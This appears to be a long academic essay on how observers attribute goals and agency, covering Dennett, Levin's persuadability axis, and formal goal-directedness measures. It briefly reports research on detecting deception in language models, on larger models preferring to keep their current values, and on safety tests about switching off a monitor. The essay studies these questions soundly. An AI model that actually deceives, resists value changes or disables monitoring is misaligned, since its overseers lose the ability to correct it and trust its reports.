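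### Predictions in new conditions

A description can fit everything a system has done so far and then fail when conditions change. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring, but Dennett points out that they would need physics to predict what it would do if someone pumped it full of liquid helium.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a similar problem in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. People who argue that AI could cause human extinction usually claim that a system will do something it has never done before because it has the wrong goal. But if having a goal just means being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, Shah asked, why should anyone expect these predictions to hold in circumstances so unlike the ones observers have seen?

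jbkjr replied that we can require an attribution to predict well in unfamiliar conditions too. To find one that does, an observer will need further assumptions about how the system works inside, though jbkjr still thinks that "agent" should be defined by behavior. Shah agreed.

This gives some reason to doubt Dennett's claim that a pattern in behavior can be real without a matching pattern inside the system. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) defends that claim and applies his idea to language in people and AI models. It suggests that probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief, since people believe things they have never thought about, such as that the moon is not made of cheese. Talking about beliefs still helps people predict one another.

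That may be enough in familiar conditions. Dennett made more pictures of black bars by scattering dots around five centers and then sharpening the blurry edges. He thinks it can be rational to describe these the same way as the earlier pictures and ignore how the program made them. But if somebody turns off the sharpening, only the new pictures will become blurry. An observer who knows only what the bars look like can't predict this.

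Behavior under new conditions can also help an observer choose between attributions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining gets it outside. Both explanations fit what it has done so far. If the owner is clearly skeptical and the dog keeps whining anyway, that is some evidence for the simpler explanation, that it has just learned that whining works.

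The same approach is harder to use on language models. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes. A model that contradicts its answer from another conversation might be lying, but it might also be playing a role or answering honestly based on a different belief. To tell these apart, Smith and colleagues recommend putting the model in closely related situations and seeing how its actions change. The researchers have to intervene, as does the dog's owner, while Jones and Brown only watch Ella and bet.

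## The view that an attribution proposes a way of working with the system

Levin builds on Dennett's intentional stance, but he asks whether an attribution helps people change what a system does as well as predict what it will do. In his view, to call a system intelligent is to propose a set of tools for working with it, or an *interaction protocol*. In *Against Mind-blindness*, a recorded talk, Levin (2025) lists rewiring, control theory, rewards and punishments, and friendship among the possible tools. Someone picks a set and tries it, and then "we can all see how well that worked out".

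Levin's 2022 paper on TAME gives the example of getting a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. An engineer could try to read the images from the neurons in the bird's brain, work out which kind of video they showed, and stimulate other neurons to make the bird walk to a button and press it. Levin doubts that anyone alive today will see this done. But a trainer can teach the pigeon to do it without knowing anything about its neurons, because the bird works out most of the task itself. Someone who calls the pigeon a learner is claiming that training will work on it.

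### The axis of persuadability

Levin places systems on what he calls the *axis of persuadability*, according to which tools are best for changing their behavior. He describes four points on it as samples from a continuum.

A mechanical clock is at the far left. Nobody can slow it down by rewarding it or arguing with it, so a repairer has to alter the mechanism and needs to know a lot about how it works.

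A thermostat comes next. To make the room warmer, someone needs to know how to read and change its setting, but not how the device reaches that temperature.

Animals that learn are further right. A trainer doesn't need to know how a dog stores its goals or how experience changes them, because the dog takes care of that. The trainer only has to supply rewards and punishments, which presumably requires knowing what this dog likes.

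People are at the far right, because an argument can change what they value and plan. Levin doesn't list what a persuader must know, but it presumably includes a language the other person understands and the kinds of reasons they accept. A very small signal can have a much larger effect. Levin notes that a few sentences of skeptical philosophy can make someone depressed.

This gives us a way to test claims about a particular thermostat. Turning the dial warms the room, while praising the thermostat or explaining that guests are coming does nothing, so it belongs at the second point. The stuck thermostat doesn't respond to its dial either. Warming the room requires opening up the thermostat, so it belongs with the clock until somebody repairs it. These tests don't show whether a thermostat loves or hates 20 degrees, but we don't need to know that to warm the room.

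"Persuadability" can suggest that intelligent systems do as they are told. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) describes the same spectrum by how much effort it takes to induce a behavior, with full agency at the end where a high-level instruction is enough. Taken literally, this makes an obedient person more of an agent than a stubborn one. Levin can avoid this result if the axis ranks systems by the kinds of tools that can change them, not by how readily they give in. For example, someone whose politics no argument has ever changed will still take another route when told that the bridge is closed. The Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that toward the right of the axis, a relationship in which each side can change the other's mind replaces control.

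### Weighing control against effort

To find where a system belongs, Levin compares what an observer gets out of a way of working with it to what the observer has to put in:

(prediction and control gained) / (effort and knowledge put in)

He gives no units for any of these, so the ratio can help compare methods but doesn't produce a score. Placing a system too far right, such as by crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams, doesn't help anyone predict or control it. Placing it too far left leads people to micromanage something that could have done the work itself, as the engineer does by wiring up the pigeon.

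Overestimating a system's agency can have very different consequences from underestimating it, although Bongard and Levin say it is no worse, since both errors make people less effective at dealing with the system. The Levin Lab describes a goal-directed system as one an engineer can trust to do things when the engineer isn't around. A farmer who underestimates a sheepdog spends an afternoon doing work the dog could have done, while one who overestimates it may come home to find the sheep on the road.

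*Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) calls the ratio of effort to results a reliable sign that someone has found the best level at which to work with a system. The ratio alone can't be a reliable sign of intelligence. One push can topple ten thousand dominoes and leave a picture on the floor, which is a large result for very little effort. We could count the days somebody spent setting up the dominoes as part of the effort, but then we should arguably also count the millions of years of evolution behind the pigeon.

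Levin has a better answer in William James's definition of intelligence, which he adopts. James, a psychologist, defined intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. If someone removes a few dominoes from a row, the ones past the gap stay standing. A dog separated from its food by a fence may walk away from the food to get around the fence. An *obstacle test* blocks a system's usual route to see whether it reaches the same goal by another, and it can distinguish the dog from the dominoes when the ratio does not.

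The ratio also depends on who is weighing the two sides. Suppose two people want to keep their dogs off the road. A fence takes a weekend to build and always works. Training takes two months and works nine times in ten, but it also works in the park. An owner who lives beside a highway might build the fence, while one who walks the dog every day might train it. They have chosen tools from different parts of the axis without disagreeing about what dogs can do. Prior knowledge matters too, since an electrician can rewire a thermostat much more easily than most people.

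Levin accepts this, and says that estimates of intelligence reveal as much about the observer as about the system. This doesn't make the estimates arbitrary. Once the owner beside the highway has said how bad a mistake would be, the owner can still be wrong about which method is better.

### Levin's denial that anything goes

In his 2025 Noema essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin answers the objection by writing that "my proposal isn't that anything goes". He says people may not simply choose the frame they like, because they must investigate what each one helps with and what it misses. Levin and Resnik similarly say that nobody should apply a mental term to a system, or rule it out, without experimental support.

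Levin uses this view to deny premise 3, that no observer is better placed than another. Someone who calls a hurricane clever has to say how they propose to work with it. If they propose to train it to stay out at sea, anyone can see that the training has failed when the hurricane comes ashore. Levin also rejects the claim that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no theory of what it knows explains the thermos better than basic thermodynamics does, or helps anyone build a better thermos.

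Elsewhere, Levin attributes goals and cognition more freely. According to the Levin Lab, even a bowling ball has a tiny goal, because it follows energy gradients. The Lab gives the example of a roller coaster, whose builder has to get the car up the hill but can leave it to come down by itself. In *A Cure For Mind-Blindness*, an interview, Levin says that even elementary particles are cognitive in the most minimal sense. They obey least-action principles, laws that identify a particle's path by how it compares with other possible paths. He provisionally concludes that nothing in our universe scores zero for cognition.

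These claims don't meet the standard he applies to the thermos. The builder can already predict from gravity that the car will come down, and gains nothing by adding that the car has a goal. In the same interview, Levin says that deciding whether there is a spirit in every rock requires experiments. Physicists have plenty of evidence for least-action principles, but that evidence doesn't show that calling a particle cognitive helps anyone work with it.

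According to *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, Hall objects to Levin's vocabulary on the grounds that a word covering both fixing a clock and convincing a colleague of a mathematical formula distinguishes nothing. This is a good objection to saying only that a system is persuadable to some degree, since Levin thinks everything is, but a weaker one to saying where on the axis the system belongs. Every parcel has some weight, so a postal clerk learns nothing from being told that a parcel has weight, but can use the information that it weighs two kilos. Likewise, saying that a device belongs with the thermostat implies that changing its target will work and that rewarding it won't.

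### When a protocol fails

The Levin Lab says anyone who estimates a system's intelligence is "taking an IQ test" too. An observer who doesn't recognize what problem a system is solving, or doesn't know how to prompt it, will underestimate it. Levin says in the interview that for decades researchers missed gene networks' ability to learn because nobody had tried to train them.

But a defender of any attribution can use the same explanation. Suppose someone spends a year rewarding a thermostat and it learns nothing. The defender can say that the trainer used the wrong reward, gave it too late or tried to teach something that thermostats can't perceive. If every failure is the observer's fault, no result counts against the attribution, so the attribution is trivial.

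It is easy to confuse the claim that a particular protocol will work with the claim that some protocol would work. For example, someone might predict that if they warm a thermostat slightly each time it switches on late, then after a hundred rounds it will switch on late more often than an untrained one of the same model. That prediction can fail. But no number of failures can refute the claim that some protocol would work, because there is always another to try, although a single success would prove it.

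A single success would refute a skeptic who says that no protocol would ever work, but no number of failures would prove the skeptic right. So Levin's request that skeptics go and check is fair only if he accepts negative results as evidence for their view, even though they aren't proof. If a dozen good trainers fail with a dozen sensible methods, a thirteenth is less likely to succeed.

Knowing how a system works can also help. If a thermostat contains only a metal strip that bends when heated and straightens when cooled, it has nowhere to keep a record of past rewards, so rewards can't teach it anything. Levin warns that people who build a machine and know its parts are often too confident that they know what it can do. This warning is sensible for complicated machines, but anyone who claims that the thermostat can learn from rewards would have to say where it could keep the record.

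What Levin says about underestimating is also in tension with the Levin Lab's view that a level of cognition belongs to the interactions an observer can have with a system, and not to the system. If that view is right, a person who can't train a particular animal is right to give it a low level relative to their own abilities, and hasn't missed anything. Attributing a level of cognition would then be a poor IQ test, because every answer would be correct for the person who gave it.

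To say that this person has made a mistake, Levin needs some other standard. He could appeal to the best protocol anyone could ever find, but which protocol is best seems to be a fact about the system itself, so this brings him close to denying premise 1. Or he could appeal to a protocol that someone has already demonstrated. The criticism would then be "you said it couldn't learn, and here is the training that works", which is easy to check and still makes the standard depend on an observer.

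The Noema essay comes close to this second option. It asks researchers to state each time where on the axis they plan to approach a system, and to treat the claim as applying only to that research effort. An attribution made this way can fail, provided the researcher also says in advance what result would count as failure.

### What resetting a target shows

A successful protocol may support a weaker attribution than its user thinks. Suppose a biologist changes a signal in some tissue, and the tissue then grows toward a different shape and corrects for injuries along the way. This is evidence that the tissue stores a target and reduces the difference between its current state and that target. A control engineer can describe this with a sensor, a setting and an error signal, without mentioning beliefs or desires.

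Levin holds that a system has a goal when goal-based tools, including those of control theory, give good prediction and control. He thinks we should stop putting quotation marks around words like "knows" when we apply them to simple systems, because the only difference from applying them to complex systems is how useful they are. By his definition a thermostat has a goal, but a control engineer learns nothing new from being told this. The charge that Levin is only renaming control loops therefore still stands for the thermostat.

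Levin and Resnik argue against explaining networks of cells purely by the electrical connections among them. They compare this to trying to understand a computer using only the equations of electromagnetism, while denying that algorithms exist. The comparison gives a good reason to want a description above the level of physics, but control theory already provides one. An engineer can use the same diagram of a feedback loop for a thermostat, a steam engine or a pancreas.

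The Levin Lab makes a similar argument about *ion channels*, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. Critics ask whether targeting these channels is just the usual molecular approach. The Lab answers that researchers can get the same effect through many channels as long as the voltage is right, so the voltage pattern matters more than the molecules. But a candle and a hot afternoon can also have the same effect on a thermostat, and temperature alone explains this.

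In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) say that explanations in terms of goals can be briefer than step-by-step ones, take less computation and suggest hypotheses, though they risk leaving things out. These are real advantages over following every step, but they are much smaller when the alternative is a control diagram with three boxes.

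Mental descriptions have a clearer advantage further right on the axis. A dog's training changes what it will do next week, which a diagram with a fixed target can't predict. But engineers also build controllers that adjust themselves, so learning alone may not show that a mental description is better. A person who knows both English and French is a better example, because the same argument can change that person's mind in either language, spoken or written. The sounds and the marks on paper have almost nothing physical in common. They share a meaning, which is the kind of pattern that Dennett's Martians would miss.

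Levin accepts that his approach could prove unnecessary. The Levin Lab says that nobody would need the concepts he borrows from behavioral science if the standard tools of complexity science were the best way to predict and control how bodies grow. A critic can ask him to say the same about control theory. He might reply that control theory is one of his own tools. That is true, but success with it supports placing tissue only as far right on his spectrum as the thermostat.

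### One system at two points

In 2022, Levin wrote that the scientist's goal is to find the optimal position for a given system. By 2025, he was urging people to give up the idea that there must be one correct answer. The Noema essay contrasts an orthopedic surgeon, who sees the body as a simple machine, with a psychoanalyst, who should see the patient as a free agent in search of meaning.

The two statements are compatible if each position is for a particular task. The surgeon wants to straighten a leg, and the analyst wants to help the patient stop being afraid to walk on it. Neither has any reason to tell the other to change tools. They can disagree if they take on the same task, such as relieving the patient's back pain. The surgeon might propose an operation, and the analyst might propose changing how the patient thinks about the pain. If both promise less pain within a year, a trial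 can compare the two treatments.

However, the surgeon's success with a chisel doesn't show that the patient is as simple as a clock. The Levin Lab defines a system's level of cognition both as the highest level that it helps to attribute to the system and as the level of the most efficient model, as if these were the same, but they can differ. A man would get out of his chair if someone told him the building was on fire, but tipping the chair over may be quicker, and that would work equally well on a sack of flour. Judging him by the most efficient method for this task would put him at the far left, even though he can understand a warning.

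The highest helpful level is the better measure of intelligence, since people can push almost anything around. But nobody can try every task and every tool, so the problem of unlimited searching returns. A low place on the axis is therefore always provisional, although one good demonstration can justify a high one. Anyone who places a slime mold beside the clock on the axis should say which tasks and tools they tried.

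## The view that a measurement must state its frame

Levin asks researchers to say where on his axis they plan to approach a system. Abel and colleagues ask more of anyone who measures agency. They argue that every part of agency depends on choices someone must make before measuring, so a verdict that omits those choices is incomplete, like a speed given without a reference frame.

### Four choices

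Abel and colleagues start from an existing definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adjusts what it does in light of them.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. This may only mean that there are two systems to measure, as when weighing a car with or without its fuel. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary might be a special case, but say their argument doesn't depend on it alone.

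Abel and colleagues compare a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball with a bird flapping its wings. The energy that moves the wall comes from the ball and its operator, whereas the bird moves its own wings. Whether a causal model traces an action back to the system depends on which variables the modeler included. An observer also needs some principle to rule out silly goals, such as their example of a rock that aims to convince everybody it is a rock, because a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior.

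Judging whether a system adapts also requires a standard. Suppose a program turns left whenever it sees red and right whenever it sees green. It adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires changing the rule.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and leave open how to make them. Their examples show that two plausible choices can lead to opposite verdicts, but one choice may still be better than the other. They suggest that Dennett's appeal to usefulness could become a rule for choosing frames. With such a rule, the choices would no longer be arbitrary.

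Even without such a rule, an observer who states the frame first can turn out to be wrong. Several researchers have proposed measures that fix the choices in advance.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining how an object moves. A *device* follows a rule that links what it senses to what it does, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* has a goal and usually makes one of the best moves toward it. The observer works out how probable each explanation makes the moves that actually happened:

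P(agent, given the moves) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the moves averaged over all the goals the observer allows, and D is the same average over all the devices. More plausible goals and devices can get more weight. The formula assumes that the observer initially considered an agent and a device equally likely.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A dot on a grid can move in four directions, and it makes ten moves to the right, straight to a target. If the only device we allow moves at random, D is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. For the agent, we allow 20 equally likely goals and assume that it makes the best move 90% of the time, which gives (1/20) × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.017. The moves are about 18,000 times more likely under the agent than under the device, and the agent's probability is over 99.99%.

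Random motion is a weak alternative explanation, though. Suppose one device in a hundred follows the rule "always go right", also with 90% accuracy. It contributes (1/100) × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0035, so the agent's advantage falls to five to one and its probability to about 83%. The dot's moves haven't changed, and both explanations fit them equally well, so the advantage is just 1/20 divided by 1/100. With 200 possible goals instead of 20, the device would have been ahead by two to one.

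Now we put a wall in the way, so the only shortest route goes up one square, right ten and down one. The dot takes it. An agent heading for the target makes each of these moves with 90% probability. "Always go right" allows a 10% chance of error, split equally among the other three directions, so it gives the moves up and down a probability of one in thirty each. Each of these two moves therefore favors the agent explanation by a factor of 27.

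| What the dot does | Devices the observer allows | Agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ten moves right | only random motion | about 18,000 |
| Ten moves right | one in a hundred always goes right | 5 |
| Twelve moves around a wall | one in a hundred always goes right | about 3,600 |

The wall example puts numbers on an obstacle test. A skeptic can still propose a device that goes right and steps around whatever is in front of it, which would shrink the agent's advantage again. Orseau and colleagues discuss the extreme case, where the observer allows every device that a computer program could describe. Some of those programs work out the best route to a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding a planning program of fixed length. They suggest also counting the time a program takes to run, but this favors agent descriptions too much because the method doesn't count the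 time agents spend planning. They propose correcting for this by giving goals a lower prior probability, which is another choice the observer has to make.

In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing four colored balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices responded only to the square in front of them and their own last move, which still allows over 100 trillion rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was better by a factor of more than 200 million. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was better by a factor of about 940. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, the agent explanation was better by a factor of nearly 100,000. This factor was larger despite the inefficient route because the balloon was hard to reach and the longer path supplied more evidence.

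On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned toward a different one. The agent explanation won easily if the observer assumed that agents sometimes change their goals, and lost easily if the observer assumed they don't. So the verdict on this path depended on an assumption about agents in general.

Orseau and colleagues also had the triangle move at random for 100 steps, and calculated a 92% probability that it was a device. But the device and agent explanations both did slightly worse than assuming that all four directions were equally likely at every step. The 92% means only that the device explanation did better than the agent explanation. To judge whether either explanation is good, an observer needs a *null model*, an unintelligent baseline such as random motion.

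Orseau and colleagues openly call the result a subjective probability and say that it takes the observer's biases and background knowledge into account.

### Changing what an action does

Before the wall went up, the dot's moves fitted "it wants to reach the target" and "it always goes right" equally well. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count something as an agent if it would change its behavior when its actions had different effects, so they would separate the two descriptions by asking what the dot would do in that case. A rock that exactly fits a pipe stops the water well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method could mistake such a rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does.

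Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Heading left gives the mouse a 30% chance of getting the cheese. Now suppose experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. If it switches to heading left, getting the cheese was a reason for its choice. They could also change the ice so that the mouse usually slips in the wrong direction. A mouse that wants the cheese should then head away from it.

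The same approach can distinguish what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The experimenters could hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. Each ordinary variable, such as the mouse's position, gets a *mechanism variable*, such as the chance of slipping, that describes how the ordinary variable depends on the others. The experimenter changes these mechanisms one at a time and records which others respond. They prove that, under five assumptions, the algorithm correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are what those decisions aim at. One assumption is that agents always choose the best available option, which no real mouse does. The proof therefore shows that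 the test is sound in an ideal case, but it is weaker evidence of how many mistakes the test would make in a laboratory.

A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. They treat AI systems trained by trial and error similarly. Once training has stopped, the system generally can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process can. A system that can read instructions is harder to classify. A language model told that two buttons have been swapped might press the other one without further training.

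The observer still chooses the variables, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the test's result is relative to this choice. If the model of the mouse leaves out both the mouse's position and the cheese, nobody can discover what the mouse's moves are for. The observer also decides which variables count as mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) that one can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent only when the model includes them.

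As with training a thermostat, the experimenter has to set a maximum number of trials in advance. Otherwise anyone who thinks the mouse wants cheese can always say that it hasn't yet noticed the cheese has moved. With a limit, though, a slow learner may unfairly fail the test.

### How well a goal predicts

Kenton's test gives a yes or no answer. MacDermott and colleagues wanted a measure of degree, and they took the idea from Dennett. A system is goal-directed toward something to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming it is trying to get that thing.

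To make a prediction from a goal, one has to say how competent the system is. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each level, they take the most random behavior that would achieve that level of success, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. (In information theory, the most random behavior is the one with maximum entropy, so they call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.) They then choose the level that predicts the actual behavior best and compare it with random guessing:

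MEG = average of [log(probability predicted from the goal) − log(probability under random guessing)]

For a system that makes many decisions, the differences are added up. A mouse that heads toward the cheese 80% of the time provides a simple example. The best prediction from the goal of getting cheese is that the mouse will head toward it with a probability of 80%. Using natural logarithms:

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

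Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that wanders at random scores zero.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. As Armstrong and Mindermann's negation argument would suggest, the measure can't distinguish pursuing a goal perfectly from pursuing the opposite goal as badly as possible. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to anything that does worse than chance. That would label the fleeing mouse as avoiding cheese, which is surely right, but the label would depend on a convention.

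The measure does better with the thermostat that is stuck at 20 degrees. Suppose the dial is at 20 half the time and at 23 the other half, and the thermostat can set the room to either temperature. We can compare it with a working thermostat on two possible goals:

| Thermostat | Goal: keep the room at 20 | Goal: match the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | 0.69 |
| Stuck | 0.69 | 0 |

Assuming that the stuck thermostat has the goal of following its dial doesn't help predict what it will do, so that goal scores zero. The observer can no longer defend the goal by adding that the thermostat is broken, because in the formula incompetence makes behavior more random rather than keeping it stuck at 20. But if the observer considers only the room's temperature, the stuck thermostat gets the highest possible score.

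MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends heavily on which variables the observer asks about. Any system whose behavior isn't random gets the maximum score if its goal can be to do whatever it does. They conclude that it would be of little use to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. Their solution is to measure goals about something other than the system's actions, such as where the mouse ends up. This excludes the most trivial goals, but the observer still has to choose what to measure, and a low score may only mean that the observer didn't think of the right variable.

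They tried the measure on a grid of four rows and ten columns. A simulated agent had to get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top row, and wind sometimes pushed it toward the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell:

| Share of random moves | Score for the goal it was given | Score for the best goal a program could find |
|---|---|---|
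| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both columns fall, as they should. But at 10%, a goal that a program found afterwards predicted the agent's moves far better than the agent's actual goal did. This is probably because the formula gives serious mistakes a lower probability than minor ones. These agents made random moves even beside the cliff, so under the formula they hardly seemed to be avoiding it. This assumption about mistakes prevents an observer from inventing excuses, but it can be wrong about how a particular system fails.

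In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and used agents that always made the best move. The score for the agents' real goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, because more ways of moving would succeed. The score for the best goal a program could find stayed above 30 throughout. The agents always headed for the nearest target squares, so those squares appeared to be their only goal, and an observer who never blocked them would attribute too narrow a goal to the agents.

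### Whether the measures measure goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind is objective. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard support this with some odd cases. In one, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way as any of getting it. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random behavior is then indistinguishable from the best behavior, and they say that whether the mouse is goal-directed depends on how we set up the model. MacDermott's formula seems to handle these cases. If every way of moving has the same result, the only prediction the formula allows is random guessing, so the score is zero, which is sensible for a mouse that can't affect what happens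 to it.

Their objection about detail is stronger. One can always add another condition to a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still come if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat? Experimenters can test some possibilities by swapping the cheese for something else, but they can't test them all, so even a well-supported claim about the mouse's goal can be only as specific as the experiments allow.

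Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to identify a network's task from its internal weights. The second program did no better than chance. They infer that networks can pursue the same goal in so many different ways that the goal leaves no common trace. The result is weak evidence for a conclusion that general. They concede that the second program may be at fault, and many researchers study a network's activity as it runs rather than its raw weights.

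*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. It tests whether a language model still pursues its goal when its surroundings change, and whether researchers can read information about the goal from the model's internal activity before and after it reasons. Each method can check the other, because the same behavior may fit several goals and the information researchers find in a network may not affect what the network does.

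### Do goals predict what language models do?

A system can fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

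Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimeters on average, full use of its abilities would give 17, and it manages 16.5. Its score is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 by making full use of its abilities.

To estimate those abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement was slightly off, so a model doing the task well would measure each block several times. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and sometimes the program altered a fifth of their moves or interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

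Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. Each model's scores were fairly consistent across tasks. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

The observer's main choice here is which abilities to list. Keeping track of measurements while planning a tower may be a separate ability, and a model that lacks it would look unmotivated.

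Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had assigned. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which they preferred. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the answers:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the result into a probability. If x is worth one unit more than y and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

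The largest models had cyclic preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in under 1% of triples, while tossing a coin for every pair would produce them in a quarter. The fitted values also predicted comparisons that Mazeika and colleagues had held back, and the predictions were better for larger models.

Consistency alone is weak evidence of values. A program that always preferred the outcome with the shorter description would almost never have circular preferences either, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But it would probably fail another of the paper's tests, which checks whether a model values a gamble at the average value of its possible results. Larger models came closer to valuing gambles this way.

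Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. The fitted values therefore had some success predicting answers to a new kind of question, though a model that always favored the most famous painting might score as well. The test also measures only what models say they would do. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models prefer to keep their current values, but they caution that this doesn't show that models actively resist changes.

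Their most striking result was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this by fitting a curve, U = *a* × ln(N) + *b*, to the value of saving N lives in each country. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in *b*) / *a*. The rate is about ten when the difference is 2.3 and *a* is 1, but also when the difference is 0.23 and *a* is 0.1. A large rate can therefore reflect a strong preference between countries or a weak response to the number of lives.

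Rajcic and Søgaard's question about detail also applies here. We can't tell from the answers alone whether they reflect a concern for lives, a concern for countries, or how such sentences usually continue.

### Testing a program that has no goals

Everitt and colleagues note that a language model can get stuck repeating itself. If a researcher counts measurements as a sign of persistence, a model that keeps repeating "measure" will look very persistent.

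Researchers can catch errors like this by giving the same test to a program that plainly lacks the goal in question, such as one that only repeats the user's last message. In a safety test, the user might describe a plan to switch off a monitoring system and ask for a reply. If the test counts any mention of switching off the monitor as a sign of dangerous intentions, it will flag this program's reply. But the dangerous words came from the user, and the rule "it repeats the last message" is enough to predict everything the program does.

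Suppose the test flags 45 of a language model's 100 replies and 40 of the echo's. The gap of five could easily be chance, so the model's 45 flags are less alarming than they would seem alone. If the test instead flags none of the echo's replies, repetition can't explain the model's result, although role-play still might.

Different tests need different controls. A program that always answers "A" could seem to have strong preferences, so Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders, which makes such a program look indifferent. In one experiment, models seemed to value some situations as a means to others, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. If the pattern had remained, the most likely explanation would have been that the method produces it from any set of answers.

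## Whether the approach has led to discoveries in biology

Levin and his colleagues often answer critics by pointing to results. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that biologists should apply words such as "memory" to cells only if doing so leads to new discoveries and abilities, and does so better than conventional approaches.

An idea can suggest a good experiment without being true, though. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists later confirmed the ring, but that did not show that anything in the dream was true. Similarly, a biologist who thinks of tissue as a problem-solver may try an experiment that nobody else would have tried. The result supports the claim that the tissue solves problems only if it was more likely under that description than under the best mechanistic one.

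It also matters whether the attribution came before the discovery. Deer farmers have long known that a wound to a branched antler can make an extra branch grow at the same place in later years, after the wounded antler has fallen off. Levin calls this pattern memory, because cells in the scalp must keep some record of the wound for months. That seems a fair description, but the farmers noticed the extra branches without it, so this example doesn't show that thinking about memory leads to discoveries.

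### Flatworms that look normal until someone cuts them

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. If a biologist cuts off the head and tail, the trunk normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. In 2010, Oviedo and other researchers used a drug to briefly block *gap junctions*, the channels through which neighboring cells exchange charged particles. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* recounts that the worms then grew a head at each end. They regrew both heads when researchers cut them again in plain water, long after the drug had left their bodies.

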